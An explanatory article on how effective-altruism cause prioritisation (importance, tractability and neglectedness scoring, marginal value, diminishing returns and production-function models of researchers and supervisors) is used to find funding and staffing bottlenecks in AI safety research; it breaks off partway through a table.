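# How cause prioritisation is used to find the bottlenecks in AI safety research

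## What a bottleneck is, and why AI safety began to look for one

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals that nobody intended. It includes technical work, such as methods for inspecting what happens inside a model, and strategic work on how companies and governments should build, test and regulate these systems.

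Cause prioritisation is the practice of comparing problems, or parts of one problem, by how much good an extra unit of money or work would do in each. It comes mostly from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find the most beneficial uses of their money and careers. They choose between causes, and then between options within a cause. EA Forum's *Cause prioritization* gives an example of the first choice, whether animal welfare deserves priority over existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. A donor who has settled on reducing the risk from AI still has to make the second choice, between technical and strategic work, and between paying for salaries, computers or training.

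Choosing between parts of a field is more complicated than choosing between causes, because the parts depend more on one another. Malaria nets work whether or not anyone campaigns for better treatment of hens, but an AI safety researcher gets little done without a supervisor, computing power and a salary. Asking which part of the field is most valuable therefore soon turns into asking which part is holding back the others.

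### Important areas, gaps and bottlenecks

A bottleneck, or limiting factor, is the input or step where a small, affordable improvement would most increase the field's useful output. An area is important if success in it would do a great deal of good, and it is a gap if little work is being done in it. A gap may or may not be a bottleneck.

An area can be important and neglected without being what holds the field back, though it is easy to assume otherwise. Few people may work on it because nobody has found a question there that research could answer. Or plenty of people may want to work on it, but no organisation will employ them. In that case the lack of jobs is the problem to fix, and it probably holds up other areas too.

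The EA Forum's *Constraints on effective altruism* compares two organisations that each have ten staff and want to grow. One lacks talent, because it has $5 million a year but has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable. The other lacks money, because it has less than $1 million, which barely covers its present costs, and has had to turn good applicants away.

Now imagine a research group that has both. It can pay for six more researchers and has forty good applicants, but its two senior researchers already supervise as many people as they can. Another donation would go unspent, and a recruitment drive would only add to the number of people waiting. If the group hired an office manager who took over a day a week of paperwork from each senior researcher, it could take on one or two of the applicants. Supervision is the bottleneck here, and the cheapest way to widen it is to hire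 someone who does no research. A 2018 survey by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, found several real organisations in this position, short of neither money nor skills. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, published that November, explains that such an organisation may be limited by management capacity, the effort of coordinating people, or uncertainty about its own plans.

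Economists have a similar idea. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2008) argued that the "binding constraints" on an economy differ from country to country, and that reformers should find the local ones before they use their limited political capital. The same caution applies to research groups, since a remedy that worked for one may do nothing for another.

### What research needs

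AI safety research needs at least nine inputs, and its results then have to get through two further steps before they make anyone safer.

| Input or later step | How a shortage would show |
|---|---|
| Money | Groups turn away suitable people because they cannot pay them |
| Junior researchers | Senior researchers run routine experiments themselves |
| Senior researchers | Projects start without anyone able to set their direction |
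| Supervision | Money and applicants both wait |
| Compute (processing power) | Researchers shrink experiments or drop them |
| Access to models | Outsiders cannot study the strongest systems, or can study only their answers |
| Organisations | Trained people find nobody to employ them |
| People who judge grants | Sound proposals wait for months, or funders fall back on familiar names |
| Good questions | Everyone is busy and the results bear little on the danger |
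| Adoption by developers | Methods work in published experiments and companies do not use them |
| Adoption by governments | Evidence exists and no rule or inspection makes use of it |

Any of these steps can be the bottleneck. The later ones are easy to forget because researchers don't control them, but if companies ignore published safety methods, doubling the number of researchers will mainly produce more papers that companies ignore. Different bottlenecks can also produce the same signs. A job may stay unfilled for a year because the pay is low, the skill is rare, or the manager is too busy to read the applications.

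It also helps to be specific about which people are needed. In 2018, 80,000 Hours urged its readers to name the skill that was short rather than speak of "talent" in general. For AI, it named four kinds of people: machine learning researchers who could do field-defining work and also understood the safety problem, people who could run a small non-profit, researchers who could clarify muddled questions of strategy, and policy experts with the standing to take influential government jobs. Such posts are often hard to fill because so few people fit them, so a shortage doesn't guarantee work for capable people in general.

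### Why the next dollar counts

Marginal value is the value of the next unit of a resource, as opposed to the average value of the units already spent. Suppose donors have put $50 million into one research area and produced 500 points of benefit, while a smaller area has received $2 million and produced 10 points. The larger area has produced more benefit both in total and on average, at 10 points per million dollars against 5. But if its best projects already have funding, so that another million there would add only 2 points while another million in the smaller area would add 6, the next million should go to the smaller area.

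Let V(x) be the good that an area produces on a budget of x. Total importance concerns how high V can rise, but where a donor should give depends on V′(x), the slope of V at the present budget. A donor does the most good by moving money from areas where the slope is shallow to areas where it is steep, until the slopes are equal. Nobody observes these slopes directly, so a common shortcut is to estimate them by multiplying scores for importance, tractability and neglectedness.

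A bottleneck is a place where an additional unit of resources would achieve a lot, provided the unit is big enough to have an effect. For example, funding a supervisor's full salary may achieve a good deal, while funding half of it may achieve nothing.

The marginal cost of hiring someone can also be much higher than their salary. 80,000 Hours used the example of an organisation with ten equally paid staff that raises salaries by 10% to attract one more person. Suppose everyone earns $100,000 and, in fairness, the existing staff get the raise too. Their raises cost $100,000 a year and the new employee's salary is $110,000, so the eleventh employee costs $210,000 a year. This is one reason an organisation with money available may still be unable to solve a staff shortage by spending more.

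The same reasoning can help show whether a field lacks money or people. In 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), the test is whether adding a paid worker with a certain skill would produce much more progress than adding the worker's salary in cash. In a version of this test, 80,000 Hours asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was about £100,000, and two were in the millions. The sample was tiny, and 80,000 Hours warned of complications, but answers that far above a salary suggest that money was not what those laboratories lacked most.

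### From the case for prioritisation to the disputes over scarcity

Around 2012, most people in effective altruism could have said without a test that money was the bottleneck. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, recalled in a 2020 interview (80,000 Hours, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*) that there were interested people but hardly any money, and that his organisation paid salaries of about £15,000 a year.

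The argument for studying where money should go came soon afterwards. Paul Christiano, then a computer science student at Berkeley, wrote in *The best reason to give later* (2013) that a small fraction of charitable activity produced much of what donors learned, and that most effective altruists would do better to pay for learning or save their money. In *Conversation with Paul Christiano on Cause Prioritization Research* (Christiano and Grace, 2014), he said it would not surprise him if philanthropy in the far future were ten or a hundred times as effective as it was then, and that early research would help mainly by building the expertise to get there. He wanted people to compare causes before charities, because judging a charity takes deep knowledge of its field, and a funder has to choose which field to learn about first. Katja Grace, a research assistant at the Machine Intelligence Research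 Institute, an early AI safety organisation, asked why the effort shouldn't go to outreach instead if funders ignore such research. Christiano, already using "bottleneck" in its present sense, replied that many more funders might come to care, and that a primary bottleneck was the quality of the research itself.

Grace then tried to estimate the size of the opportunity. In September 2014, in 80,000 Hours' *Cause overview*, she found that organisations doing public prioritisation research spent about $3 million a year in total, and guessed that their work might influence several billion. Her clearest example was the Copenhagen Consensus Center, a think tank that ranks policies by costs and benefits and had spent very roughly $15 million in its history. If all it had done was redirect $820 million, it would have paid for itself by making that spending 1.8% better (15 divided by 820). Grace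 thought this very plausible, though she had not checked the strength of the evidence that the Center had redirected the money.

Owen Cotton-Barratt brought the approach inside AI safety. In March 2014 he was lead researcher at the new Global Priorities Project, which planned to try several kinds of work and keep the most valuable (Grace, 2014, *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project*). By 2017 he and colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, and the Centre for Effective Altruism were comparing kinds of safety research. In an interview that year, Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, he described the task as working out which kinds of work the field would have plenty of and which it would lack, so that resources could be directed to the kinds it would lack. Seb Farquhar had analysed the field's funding,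 and Max Dalton had built a mathematical model of how money and people produce progress.

The interview also raised two difficulties that remain. First, technical projects fit a model better than strategic ones because their results come sooner and are clearer, so a funder who trusts the model may neglect work that it measures badly. Second, the ranking depends on when advanced AI arrives. If it is five years away, researchers should perhaps do only the most essential work, but if it is thirty years away, they have time for more theory. As an example of wasted effort, the article suggested that researchers might spend years making neural networks safe, only for advanced AI to run on something else. Nearly a decade later, the leading systems are still neural networks, so a funder who had avoided that work for this reason would have chosen badly.

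A former organiser of London's effective altruism community complained in August 2020, in *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research*, that research on particular causes had deepened while comparison between causes had not. The organiser scored the movement out of ten on each of five kinds of prioritisation research, for a total of 14 out of 50. The scores were subjective and based on organisations' published plans, not interviews. Still, the complaint fits the history, since people had mostly moved on to choosing within causes they had already picked.

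People in AI safety disagreed about what was scarce. In 2015, 80,000 Hours claimed that it was talent. Elon Musk had just given $10 million for safety research, and Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, had added $1 million, which it judged necessary to pay for the remaining high-quality proposals. Other rich donors wanted to fund researchers but thought there were too few good ones. Higher salaries would not help much, because the skills took years to acquire and few people were interested. But the same article also mentioned funders who held back because they doubted that the research could succeed at all, and who were waiting for a demonstration of progress.

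By late 2018, 80,000 Hours was reporting that some jobs that had been hard to fill a couple of years before now drew more good applicants than employers could tell apart. Yet few new organisations were starting, even though there seemed to be both money and people. In March 2019, an anonymous critic with ties to several young projects argued in *EA is vetting-constrained* that funders had too few staff to judge unfamiliar applicants, so they gave to established groups. The evidence was anecdotal. One project had approached at least four funders; three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision from November to December and then until after the holidays.

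Some grantmakers disagreed in the comments. A manager of the EA Meta Fund said the fund had received fewer applications than it expected and could have spent more time on them. About a quarter got money and about half clearly fell short. This is better evidence than an anecdote, but it concerns a fund for building up the effective altruism movement. Another commenter thought that in AI alignment, the problem of making systems pursue the aims their makers intend, the scarcest resource was the time of the few senior experts whom grantmakers had to consult. The commenter therefore thought that hiring more grantmakers would help less than one might expect. Someone else pointed out that venture capitalists manage without being leading experts in what they fund.

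Two years later, the money had grown again. Todd (2021), in *Is effective altruism growing?*, estimated that effective altruism had about $46 billion in committed funds and some 7,400 active members, and was spending about $420 million a year. He called the figures extremely rough, and they covered every cause. Much of the total was the wealth of the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Todd warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value, and it went bankrupt in November 2022.

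*How to turn money into AI safety?*, published in August 2021, set talent aside and examined what kept funding from producing more AI safety work. Every new employee needs supervision from someone experienced and trusted, which limits how fast organisations can grow. New organisations face the same limit, because funders want founders with a reputation, which founders get by working in existing groups. The article concluded that if the field was going to need many more groups later, it had to start growing them immediately.

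A commenter answered that the bottleneck came earlier, because nobody yet knew how to frame the safety problem or which questions to ask. Without that knowledge, nobody could write the textbook or divide the work into pieces for new staff to pursue in parallel. The first writer agreed, but thought that people still had plenty of ideas for making local progress. He had enough untested ideas about the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 to keep perhaps one assistant busy, and thought a group could form around people with ideas to spare. The commenter granted that this would work on a small scale, but thought that with a great deal of money, funders who did not know what they were looking for would end up paying whoever was best at impressing them. The first writer's view implies that a rich donor should pay experienced researchers to take on trainees, but if the commenter was right, much of that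 money would be wasted until somebody had worked out what to train them in.

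## Scoring research areas by importance, tractability and neglectedness

The usual shortcut for estimating what the next dollar would achieve is to multiply scores for importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN). Importance is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is how much progress extra resources would bring. Neglectedness is how little money or work the problem gets.

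Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, created the framework. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns it into a formula, which 80,000 Hours developed with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute. The framework was mainly meant for comparing whole causes, such as solar energy and criminal justice reform. But 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* says that people who have already chosen an area can apply the same three factors to projects within it, and gives research into malaria or HIV as an example.

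### The formula and an example

The formula multiplies three ratios:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The ratios on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar.

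The same thing in terms of slopes: if solving the whole problem is worth S, and a budget of x solves a fraction f(x) of it, then V(x) = S × f(x) and

V′(x) = S × [x f′(x)] × (1/x)

Here S is importance, x f′(x) is the share solved per proportional increase in the budget, and 1/x is neglectedness.

In an invented example, solving research area A would be worth 100 units of good, and solving area B would be worth 40. Area A gets $50 million a year, and area B gets $5 million. Doubling the resources of either area would solve 5% of its problem. We assume that progress is linear, so a 20% increase in resources would solve 1%.

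| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done per 1% of the problem solved | 1 unit | 0.4 units |
| Share solved per 1% increase in resources | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Increase in resources from an extra $1M | 2% | 20% |
| Good done by an extra $1M | 0.10 units | 0.40 units |

An extra million dollars achieves four times as much in B as in A, although B is the less important problem, because it is a much larger addition to B's budget. This assumes linear returns, but the result changes little if returns diminish logarithmically, as 80,000 Hours thinks they probably do. Each doubling of funding then solves the same share of the problem, and the extra million yields about 0.14 units in A and 0.53 in B.

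Now suppose that B is short of supervisors, so that only a quarter of the new money turns into research. The extra million then yields 0.10 units in B, the same as in A. Lowering B's tractability from 5% to 1.25% would make the formula give the right answer, but an area with plenty of supervisors and a much harder problem could also score 1.25%. If spending $200,000 of the million on another supervisor meant that the other $800,000 all turned into research, B would yield 0.32 units, about three times as much as A. A donor with only the scores would see a tie, because ITN scores don't show what limits each area.

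In practice, 80,000 Hours adds points instead of multiplying ratios. The factors vary so much between causes that it uses a logarithmic scale, where two points stand for a factor of ten. As an example of this variation, it cites spending of about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on tackling factory farming. A problem that gets $10 million a year scores 8 for neglectedness, and one that gets $100 million scores 6. A problem scores 6 for tractability if doubling the effort would solve 10% of it, and 4 if doubling the effort would solve only 1%.

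On this scale, B's fourfold advantage comes to about 1.2 points. 80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when the gap is at least 4 points, a hundredfold difference, and regards 3 points or less as a close call. This seriously limits the method's use within a single field. Global health and factory farming may differ a thousandfold on neglectedness alone. But two areas of AI safety that share funders, methods and some of their researchers may well differ by a factor of four, and the scores are too rough to show which of them ranks higher.

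The scoring rules also hide which input is scarce, which is what someone looking for a bottleneck most needs to know. When an area's money and staff numbers give different neglectedness scores, 80,000 Hours uses the lower score, which belongs to the more plentiful input. An area with a lot of money and hardly any trained people therefore counts as crowded. This gauges total effort fairly if money can buy whatever is missing, but it is misleading for complementary inputs, where more of one does little without more of the other.

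### Dots for open problems, and bets on neglected ideas

Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, applied the three factors to AI safety in 2022. He and a co-author listed open problems that bore on existential risk and suited experimental work, and gave each one up to three dots per factor. Under alignment they had four areas:

- power-averseness, or training systems not to gain more power than they need
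- honest AI, or models that assert only what they hold to be true
- moral decision-making
- automated moral philosophy, in which AI systems would do original work in ethics

All four areas got three dots for importance and three for neglectedness. Automated moral philosophy got one dot for tractability and the others got two, so it came last and the other three tied. Areas where a handful of people worked got the same neglectedness rating as automated moral philosophy, where nobody did.

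The explanations beside the dots are more useful than the dots themselves. Power-averseness and moral decision-making have identical scores but faced different obstacles. Progress on power-averseness depended on sequential decision-making, in which a system chooses a series of actions, and that branch of machine learning was less developed than others. Good work on moral decision-making required a course or two in normative ethics, which few machine learning researchers had taken. A donor could have eased the shortage of ethical training by paying for courses, but power-averseness first needed technical progress elsewhere. The ratings describe the field in 2022. Hendrycks and his co-author expected honest AI to become less neglected soon, because it was easy to persuade other machine learning researchers of the idea's value.

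AE Studio, a technology company with an alignment research team, gives neglectedness a much larger role. It used to work on brain-computer interfaces, hoping they would enhance human intelligence in time to help with alignment. It gave up that hope as OpenAI released GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in quick succession, and moved into alignment partly because so few people were working on it. AE Studio argues for trying many long shots, a strategy it calls "neglected approaches", because nobody knows which ideas will work and most of the field's money and talent goes to a few established agendas.

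Research ideas that are each unlikely to work can still be worth trying as a group. If each of twenty ideas has an independent 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The chance is lower if the ideas tend to fail together, for example because nobody has a reliable test of whether a model is aligned. The calculation also assumes that there are enough people to try each idea properly. *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an outside summary, estimates that the programme has the equivalent of 15 full-time staff, which is fewer than one per idea in this example.

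AE Studio has said the strategy was already validated by its earlier work, in which it beat leading neuroscience laboratories in a competition to model brain activity. The win is good evidence of engineering skill but weaker evidence for choosing alignment research this way, because alignment research has no agreed score, as a competition does, to identify the long shot that deserves more money.

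A more specific reason to expect the programme to be useful is that AE Studio provides engineers, research managers and compute, and the outside summary describes its partners as theorists who could use engineers. A promising idea may be neglected because its author can't build a prototype, in which case engineering is the bottleneck and AE Studio supplies it. But an idea can look equally neglected because specialists saw a flaw in it, and then engineers won't help.

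AE Studio is at least right to look for neglected solutions as well as neglected problems. As *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* points out, a well-funded problem may still have good solutions that nobody is pursuing. But solutions are harder to score than problems, because there are more of them and some haven't been thought of yet.

### Counting the same thing twice

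People who score areas informally often count neglect twice. They call an area tractable because few people have tried it, so the easy discoveries are still there, and then give it more points for being neglected. Hendrycks's entry for power-averseness comes close to this. It has three dots for neglectedness because only a handful of people were working on it, and the explanation of its tractability score includes the fact that there was plenty of easy early work because almost nobody had started.

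In the example above, an extra million dollars solves 0.1% of problem A and 1% of problem B, a tenfold difference that comes entirely from their budgets. If someone treats this as a difference in tractability and then also multiplies by neglectedness, B looks forty times better than A instead of four.

80,000 Hours dealt with this by replacing its qualitative solvability score with the share of a problem that doubling its resources would solve. Doubling B's budget costs $5 million and doubling A's costs $50 million, so the size of the budget now enters the formula only through neglectedness.

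A related mistake comes from how people draw the boundaries of an area. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to score higher than a broad one, and that someone could define a problem to get the answer they want. Suppose area A consists of ten equal parts, each worth 10 units and receiving $5 million. An extra million in any part yields 0.10 units, the same as in A as a whole, so dividing the area doesn't change the result as long as importance and funding are both divided. But if an enthusiast for one part combines that part's budget with the importance of the whole area, they get 1.0 units, which is ten times too high. This mistake is easy to make in AI safety, where someone can describe almost any narrow topic as essential to preventing a catastrophe and then count only the few people who work on it.

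### Estimating the value of a grant directly

Under the stricter definitions, the three separate factors may be unnecessary. Anyone who can estimate all three already has an estimate of the good done per dollar, and could have tried to estimate that directly.

The research group described earlier had money and applicants but too little supervision. To judge whether it should hire an office manager, a donor needs to know the salary, how much of the senior researchers' time the manager would free, and what one or two more junior researchers would produce. An estimate based on these takes the shortage of supervision into account from the start. The donor doesn't need to know what solving AI safety would be worth in total or how much the world spends on it, or to assume that returns diminish.

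80,000 Hours thinks direct estimates make sense where the data exist, as they often do in health, but are extremely difficult to make for political advocacy and for original research, where nobody knows how long a discovery will take. Much of AI safety has the same problem. It is easier to find out roughly what the field spends, and to guess what doubling that spending would achieve, than to estimate what an extra $1,000 would achieve. Separate guesses about each factor are also easier for other people to check.

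The objection is stronger for choices within the field than for choices between causes. A donor can use ITN to rule out areas that look a hundred times worse than the rest. But a donor choosing between two grants usually knows who would do the work and what they lack, and area scores leave that out.

### When a lack of researchers is a bad sign

The 2017 essay *Against neglectedness* argued that effective altruists valued neglectedness highly with very little justification. The usual justification is that people take the best opportunities first, so later money does less. In some research, however, later money can do more. For instance, a test for deception in AI models may require realistic test cases, access to strong models and a team that can run the experiments. If the first $5 million pays for only two of these, it may produce almost nothing, while the next $5 million makes the test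 work. When an area like this has little funding, there is reason to expect little from a small grant.

80,000 Hours replies that diminishing returns are the norm for whole problems, and that increasing returns are more likely within organisations. It accepts that increasing returns might also occur at very small scales within a problem, but doubts even this, because early work helps people decide whether to put more into the area. This reply defends ITN well for comparing global health with climate change, but less well for comparing research areas within AI safety, where an area may consist of five people and one shared set of tools.

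The formula can handle increasing returns if the person using it estimates tractability honestly. If doubling the funding for problem B would solve 20% of it by completing a missing set of tools, B's score should go up. But a fifth of that money would not necessarily bring a fifth of the benefit, since a grant too small to complete the tools may achieve nothing.

Neglectedness can mislead even when returns diminish. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that it is a weak proxy for the value of extra money if other funders are well informed and have similar values. Such funders will already have moved their money towards whatever looked best, until another dollar did about as much good in every area. If an area still has little money, they probably found little there worth funding.

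80,000 Hours similarly warns that neglect is a good sign only if other people have neglected the area for bad reasons. Its main example is that most people care too little about future generations. That may explain why the world spends so little on AI safety, but it can't explain why AI safety funders, who mostly do care about future generations, spend little on one part of it. Better explanations would be that they lack time to judge unfamiliar work, or know nobody who could lead it. If a donor finds a reason like these, they have a specific problem to fix. Otherwise, the low spending is only weak evidence that the area deserves more.

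### Work that might do harm

The calculations so far assume that progress in an area is good, but people in AI safety sometimes disagree about that. Hendrycks and his co-author looked for research with few "capabilities externalities", side effects that make AI systems more capable in general. They preferred research on honesty to research on truthfulness, because a truthful model also has to be accurate, and greater accuracy makes models more capable. AE Studio, by contrast, wants alignment research that also makes AI systems more capable. It expects systems to keep learning and improving after release, and thinks alignment will survive those changes only if it adds to their capabilities.

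A method that improved both alignment and capability would count as risky on Hendrycks's criteria and as especially promising on AE Studio's. More careful scoring would not resolve this, because the two sides disagree about whether the capability gain is good, and anyone using the formula has to decide that first.

Moderate doubt about whether extra funding does good or harm can outweigh the differences that ITN measures. In the original example, an extra million dollars did 0.40 units of good in B. If there is a 30% chance that it does 0.40 units of harm instead, the expected value is 0.7 × 0.40 − 0.3 × 0.40, or 0.16 units. If the chance of harm is 37.5%, B is no better than A, and at 50% the expected value is zero.

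In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities published a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, which compares work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk and includes the possibility of harm. Users enter a range of values for each uncertain quantity, and the model calculates results for 150,000 random combinations of those values. In each one, chance determines whether the project succeeds, changes nothing or backfires. An existential risk project that backfires can cause an extinction that would not otherwise have happened, and the default settings give AI work a significant chance of backfiring.

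Under the model's default settings, a multibillion-dollar project against AI misalignment had a 97.3% chance of having no effect. Any effect it did have was 70% likely to be good, so the project had about a 1.9% chance of helping and a 0.8% chance of doing harm. For someone who cares only about the average result, the estimated benefit was 154 years of healthy life per $1,000. For the most risk-averse person considered, the figure was −56, which is worse than leaving the money unspent.

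These numbers illustrate how the model works and are poor evidence about any real project. Rethink Priorities told users not to put much weight on the default values, and agreed with a commenter that it was odd for the huge AI project to be more likely to fail than a small one. When users allow for a long future, 150,000 draws are too few to show even whether existential risk work has a positive or negative expected value, and the average stabilises only after billions. Most of the value comes from rare cases in which humanity survives for a very long time and spreads quickly through space.

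Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* looked more closely at the donor's attitude to risk. It compared a risky kind of existential risk project, with a larger expected benefit but less certainty that the effect would be good, with a safer kind that was more likely to have some effect and less likely to backfire. The results depended on what the donor wanted to avoid:

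- Donors who especially dislike wasting their money or causing harm should reject the risky projects even if their aversion is slight. The safer projects survive a little of this aversion but not a moderate amount.
- Donors who count a lower probability of catastrophe as a success in itself can still find the safer projects clearly worthwhile. The risky ones become worse than doing nothing once the donor is sufficiently averse to uncertain odds.
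- Donors who most want to avoid the worst states of the world have a strong reason to fund existential risk work, provided that its effects last for tens of thousands of years and they don't also penalise uncertain odds.

Even a mild aversion to waste can rule out every existential risk project the report considered. Given a choice between saving 10 people for certain and a gamble that might save 1,000, someone who cares only about the average outcome will gamble if the chance of success is above 1%. In one of the report's models, someone who insists on at least a 3% chance should not fund any of the projects.

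*Better difference-making views* raises a good objection to using that attitude as a guide. It argues that once people count every way an action could backfire, including ways nobody has foreseen, aversion to making things worse tends to favour doing nothing. Advice against nearly every grant is little help to a donor who has already decided to fund AI safety. The comparison between risky and safer projects is more useful, since it gives them a reason to prefer work with several likely benefits and few ways to go wrong, even when a bolder project has a higher expected benefit.

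Rethink Priorities has since moved further from ITN. In May 2026 it launched a fund that divides donations between causes, and criticised first splitting money between causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. It argued that donors pay for particular projects, and that projects within a cause differ greatly in what they achieve and how likely they are to do harm. Its model estimates how much good each of several charitable funds would do with extra money now, and how quickly that falls as the charitable fund receives more, under eight attitudes to risk. The model then allocates the budget $2 million at a time, lowering a charitable fund's score each time it receives money.

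This is better than inferring diminishing returns from the size of a budget, though the estimates still depend on the judgement of Rethink Priorities, outside experts and the fund managers. But the model treats Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund, which pays for AI safety work, as a single option whose only input is money. A shortage of supervisors at AI safety groups would make the estimated value of further donations fall faster, and so would a shortage of good ideas.

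## Modelling how money, people and supervision combine

Distinguishing a shortage of supervisors from a shortage of ideas or suitable applicants requires a production function, a formula that calculates output from the amounts of several inputs. Starting with a single input is easiest because it shows how fast the value of money should fall as a field grows.

### How quickly returns diminish

Returns diminish when each extra unit of a resource achieves less than the one before, as most people expect of research. Owen Cotton-Barratt made the idea more exact. In a field with many different problems, Cotton-Barratt argued, the total benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested:

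B(R) = a + k ln R, so B′(R) = k/R

Here R is the resources invested, and a and k are constants for the field. Each doubling of R adds the same benefit and halves what the next dollar achieves. In terms of the ITN formula, tractability stays constant as the field grows, and the next dollar is worth less only because the field becomes less neglected.

To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose a field has thirty open problems that are about equally useful to solve. Ten would cost about $10,000 each, ten about $100,000 each and ten about $1 million each. Researchers who start with the cheapest would solve the first ten for about $100,000, the next ten for about $1 million and the last ten for about $10 million. Each set of ten adds about the same benefit as the previous set but costs ten times as much.

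Cotton-Barratt's derivation assumes that the difficulty of problems varies smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that it has little to do with how useful the solutions are, and that no single discovery is far more important than the rest. The result doesn't depend much on how well researchers choose problems. If they always pick the one with the best ratio of benefit to cost, returns are still roughly logarithmic. If they know nothing and work on every problem at once, returns fall a little more slowly. He simulated this with 100 equally useful problems, each 5% harder than the last. Increasing resources from 200 units to 1,000 cut the marginal return to about a quarter, compared with a fifth under the logarithmic rule.

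The idea has some historical support. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate scientific discoveries had come at a steady pace while the resources going into science grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Cotton-Barratt found the same pattern in new drugs approved in the United States, though he accepted that it could have other causes. He also illustrated how to use the rule with medical research. If spending rises by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase in resources adds about 0.6 months of healthy life, and doubling them would add about 14 months.

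It is less clear that the rule fits AI safety. Cotton-Barratt expected it to break down at the beginning and end of a field, with early returns higher than the rule predicts. He cited work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root one in young fields. If a field's resources quadruple, the next dollar achieves a quarter as much under the logarithmic rule and half as much under the square-root rule. But Cotton-Barratt pointed out that counting first-rate contributors is a doubtful way to measure progress.

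Which curve people choose depends on what opportunities they think are left. In the discussion of *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a defender of the logarithmic rule accepted that a different curve might fit if there are a great many ways to spend money that each do a little good. The EA Forum's *Diminishing returns* cites Michael Dickens, who argued in 2016 that diminishing returns were not yet detectable in work on existential risk. The logarithm is a sensible default for funders who know little about a field, but those who know more should depart from it.

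Max Dalton, who had worked with Cotton-Barratt on comparing kinds of safety research, distinguished two kinds of funding gap in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (2017). A charity has a "strict" gap if extra money is useful up to some amount and useless beyond it. Charities often talk as if this were so, but Dalton suspected that nobody really believed it. A "relative" gap ends where another charity becomes a better use of money. It can shrink because a better opportunity appears elsewhere, even if the charity itself hasn't changed.

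*Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017), a Centre for Effective Altruism follow-up by Dalton and Cotton-Barratt, argued that even a hard limit usually looks gradual to a donor, who doesn't know exactly where it lies. For example, suppose a donor thinks a research group can supervise between four and eight new people, with each number equally likely. For that donor, the fifth new person has an 80% chance of finding a supervisor, the sixth 60%, the seventh 40% and the eighth 20%. The group can also keep spare money for next year or spend it on increasing its capacity. This matters for absorptive capacity, the amount a field can spend in a year without a steep fall in what each dollar achieves.

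### What Dalton's model took in and gave out

The inputs to Dalton's model of AI safety progress were the funding and the number of people working on a safety problem, and the output was the amount of useful progress. In its interview with Cotton-Barratt, the Future of Life Institute gave the example of using the model to compare how much spending on strategy research would reduce existential risk with how much spending on technical research would.

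The interview gives no equations, estimates or results. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, Cotton-Barratt was to receive a related grant of about $120,000 to model the marginal cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, with diminishing returns. The inputs were to include a probability distribution for when human-level AI would arrive, and a measure of "near-sightedness", our tendency to be better at answering questions that are close at hand. He planned to estimate near-sightedness by checking how well people in the past had predicted the right responses to future problems, and to ask experts for numbers he couldn't find. After a workshop in June 2016, he also wanted the model to distinguish futures in which one actor uses AI to gain a decisive advantage from those in which nobody does.

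All this helps more with choosing between near-term and long-term work, or between technical and strategic work, than with finding a bottleneck. If "people" is one input, a new graduate counts the same as an experienced research lead, so a field with a hundred new graduates and no experienced research leads looks well staffed.

### Researchers and supervisors in two models

Employers in AI safety have reported a shortage of people who can supervise. Suppose, for example, that a field has 100 junior researchers and 15 supervisors who can each guide four people. Only 60 of the juniors can then have a supervisor.

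The fixed-proportions model assumes that a junior without a place produces nothing and a place without a junior is equally useless. Output equals the scarcest input:

Y = min(J, P) = min(100, 60) = 60

J is the number of juniors and P is the number of places. Supervision is the bottleneck in the strictest sense in this model, because another supervisor adds four places and so four units of output, while another junior adds no output.

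Real juniors without a supervisor do get something done. They read, help one another and catch a senior researcher for ten minutes after a talk. The constant-elasticity production function, which economists call CES, allows for this. With equal weights it is

Y = (½J^ρ + ½P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising organisation changes the ratio of its inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is 0.5 and supervisors become 10% more expensive relative to juniors, the organisation will employ about 5% fewer supervisors per junior. Inputs are called complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

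At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes simple:

Y = 2 / (1/100 + 1/60) = 75

Output is higher than 60 because the 40 juniors without a place now contribute something. One more junior adds ½ × (75/100)², or about 0.28 units. One more place adds ½ × (75/60)², or about 0.78 units. A supervisor brings four places and so adds about 3.1 units, as much as about 11 juniors. If a supervisor costs five times as much as a junior, money spent on supervisors achieves about 2.2 times as much as money spent on juniors.

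Other elasticities give the following results for the same 100 juniors and 15 supervisors. The last column again assumes that a supervisor costs five times as much as a junior.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Added by one more junior | Added by one more supervisor | Supervisor's advantage per dollar |
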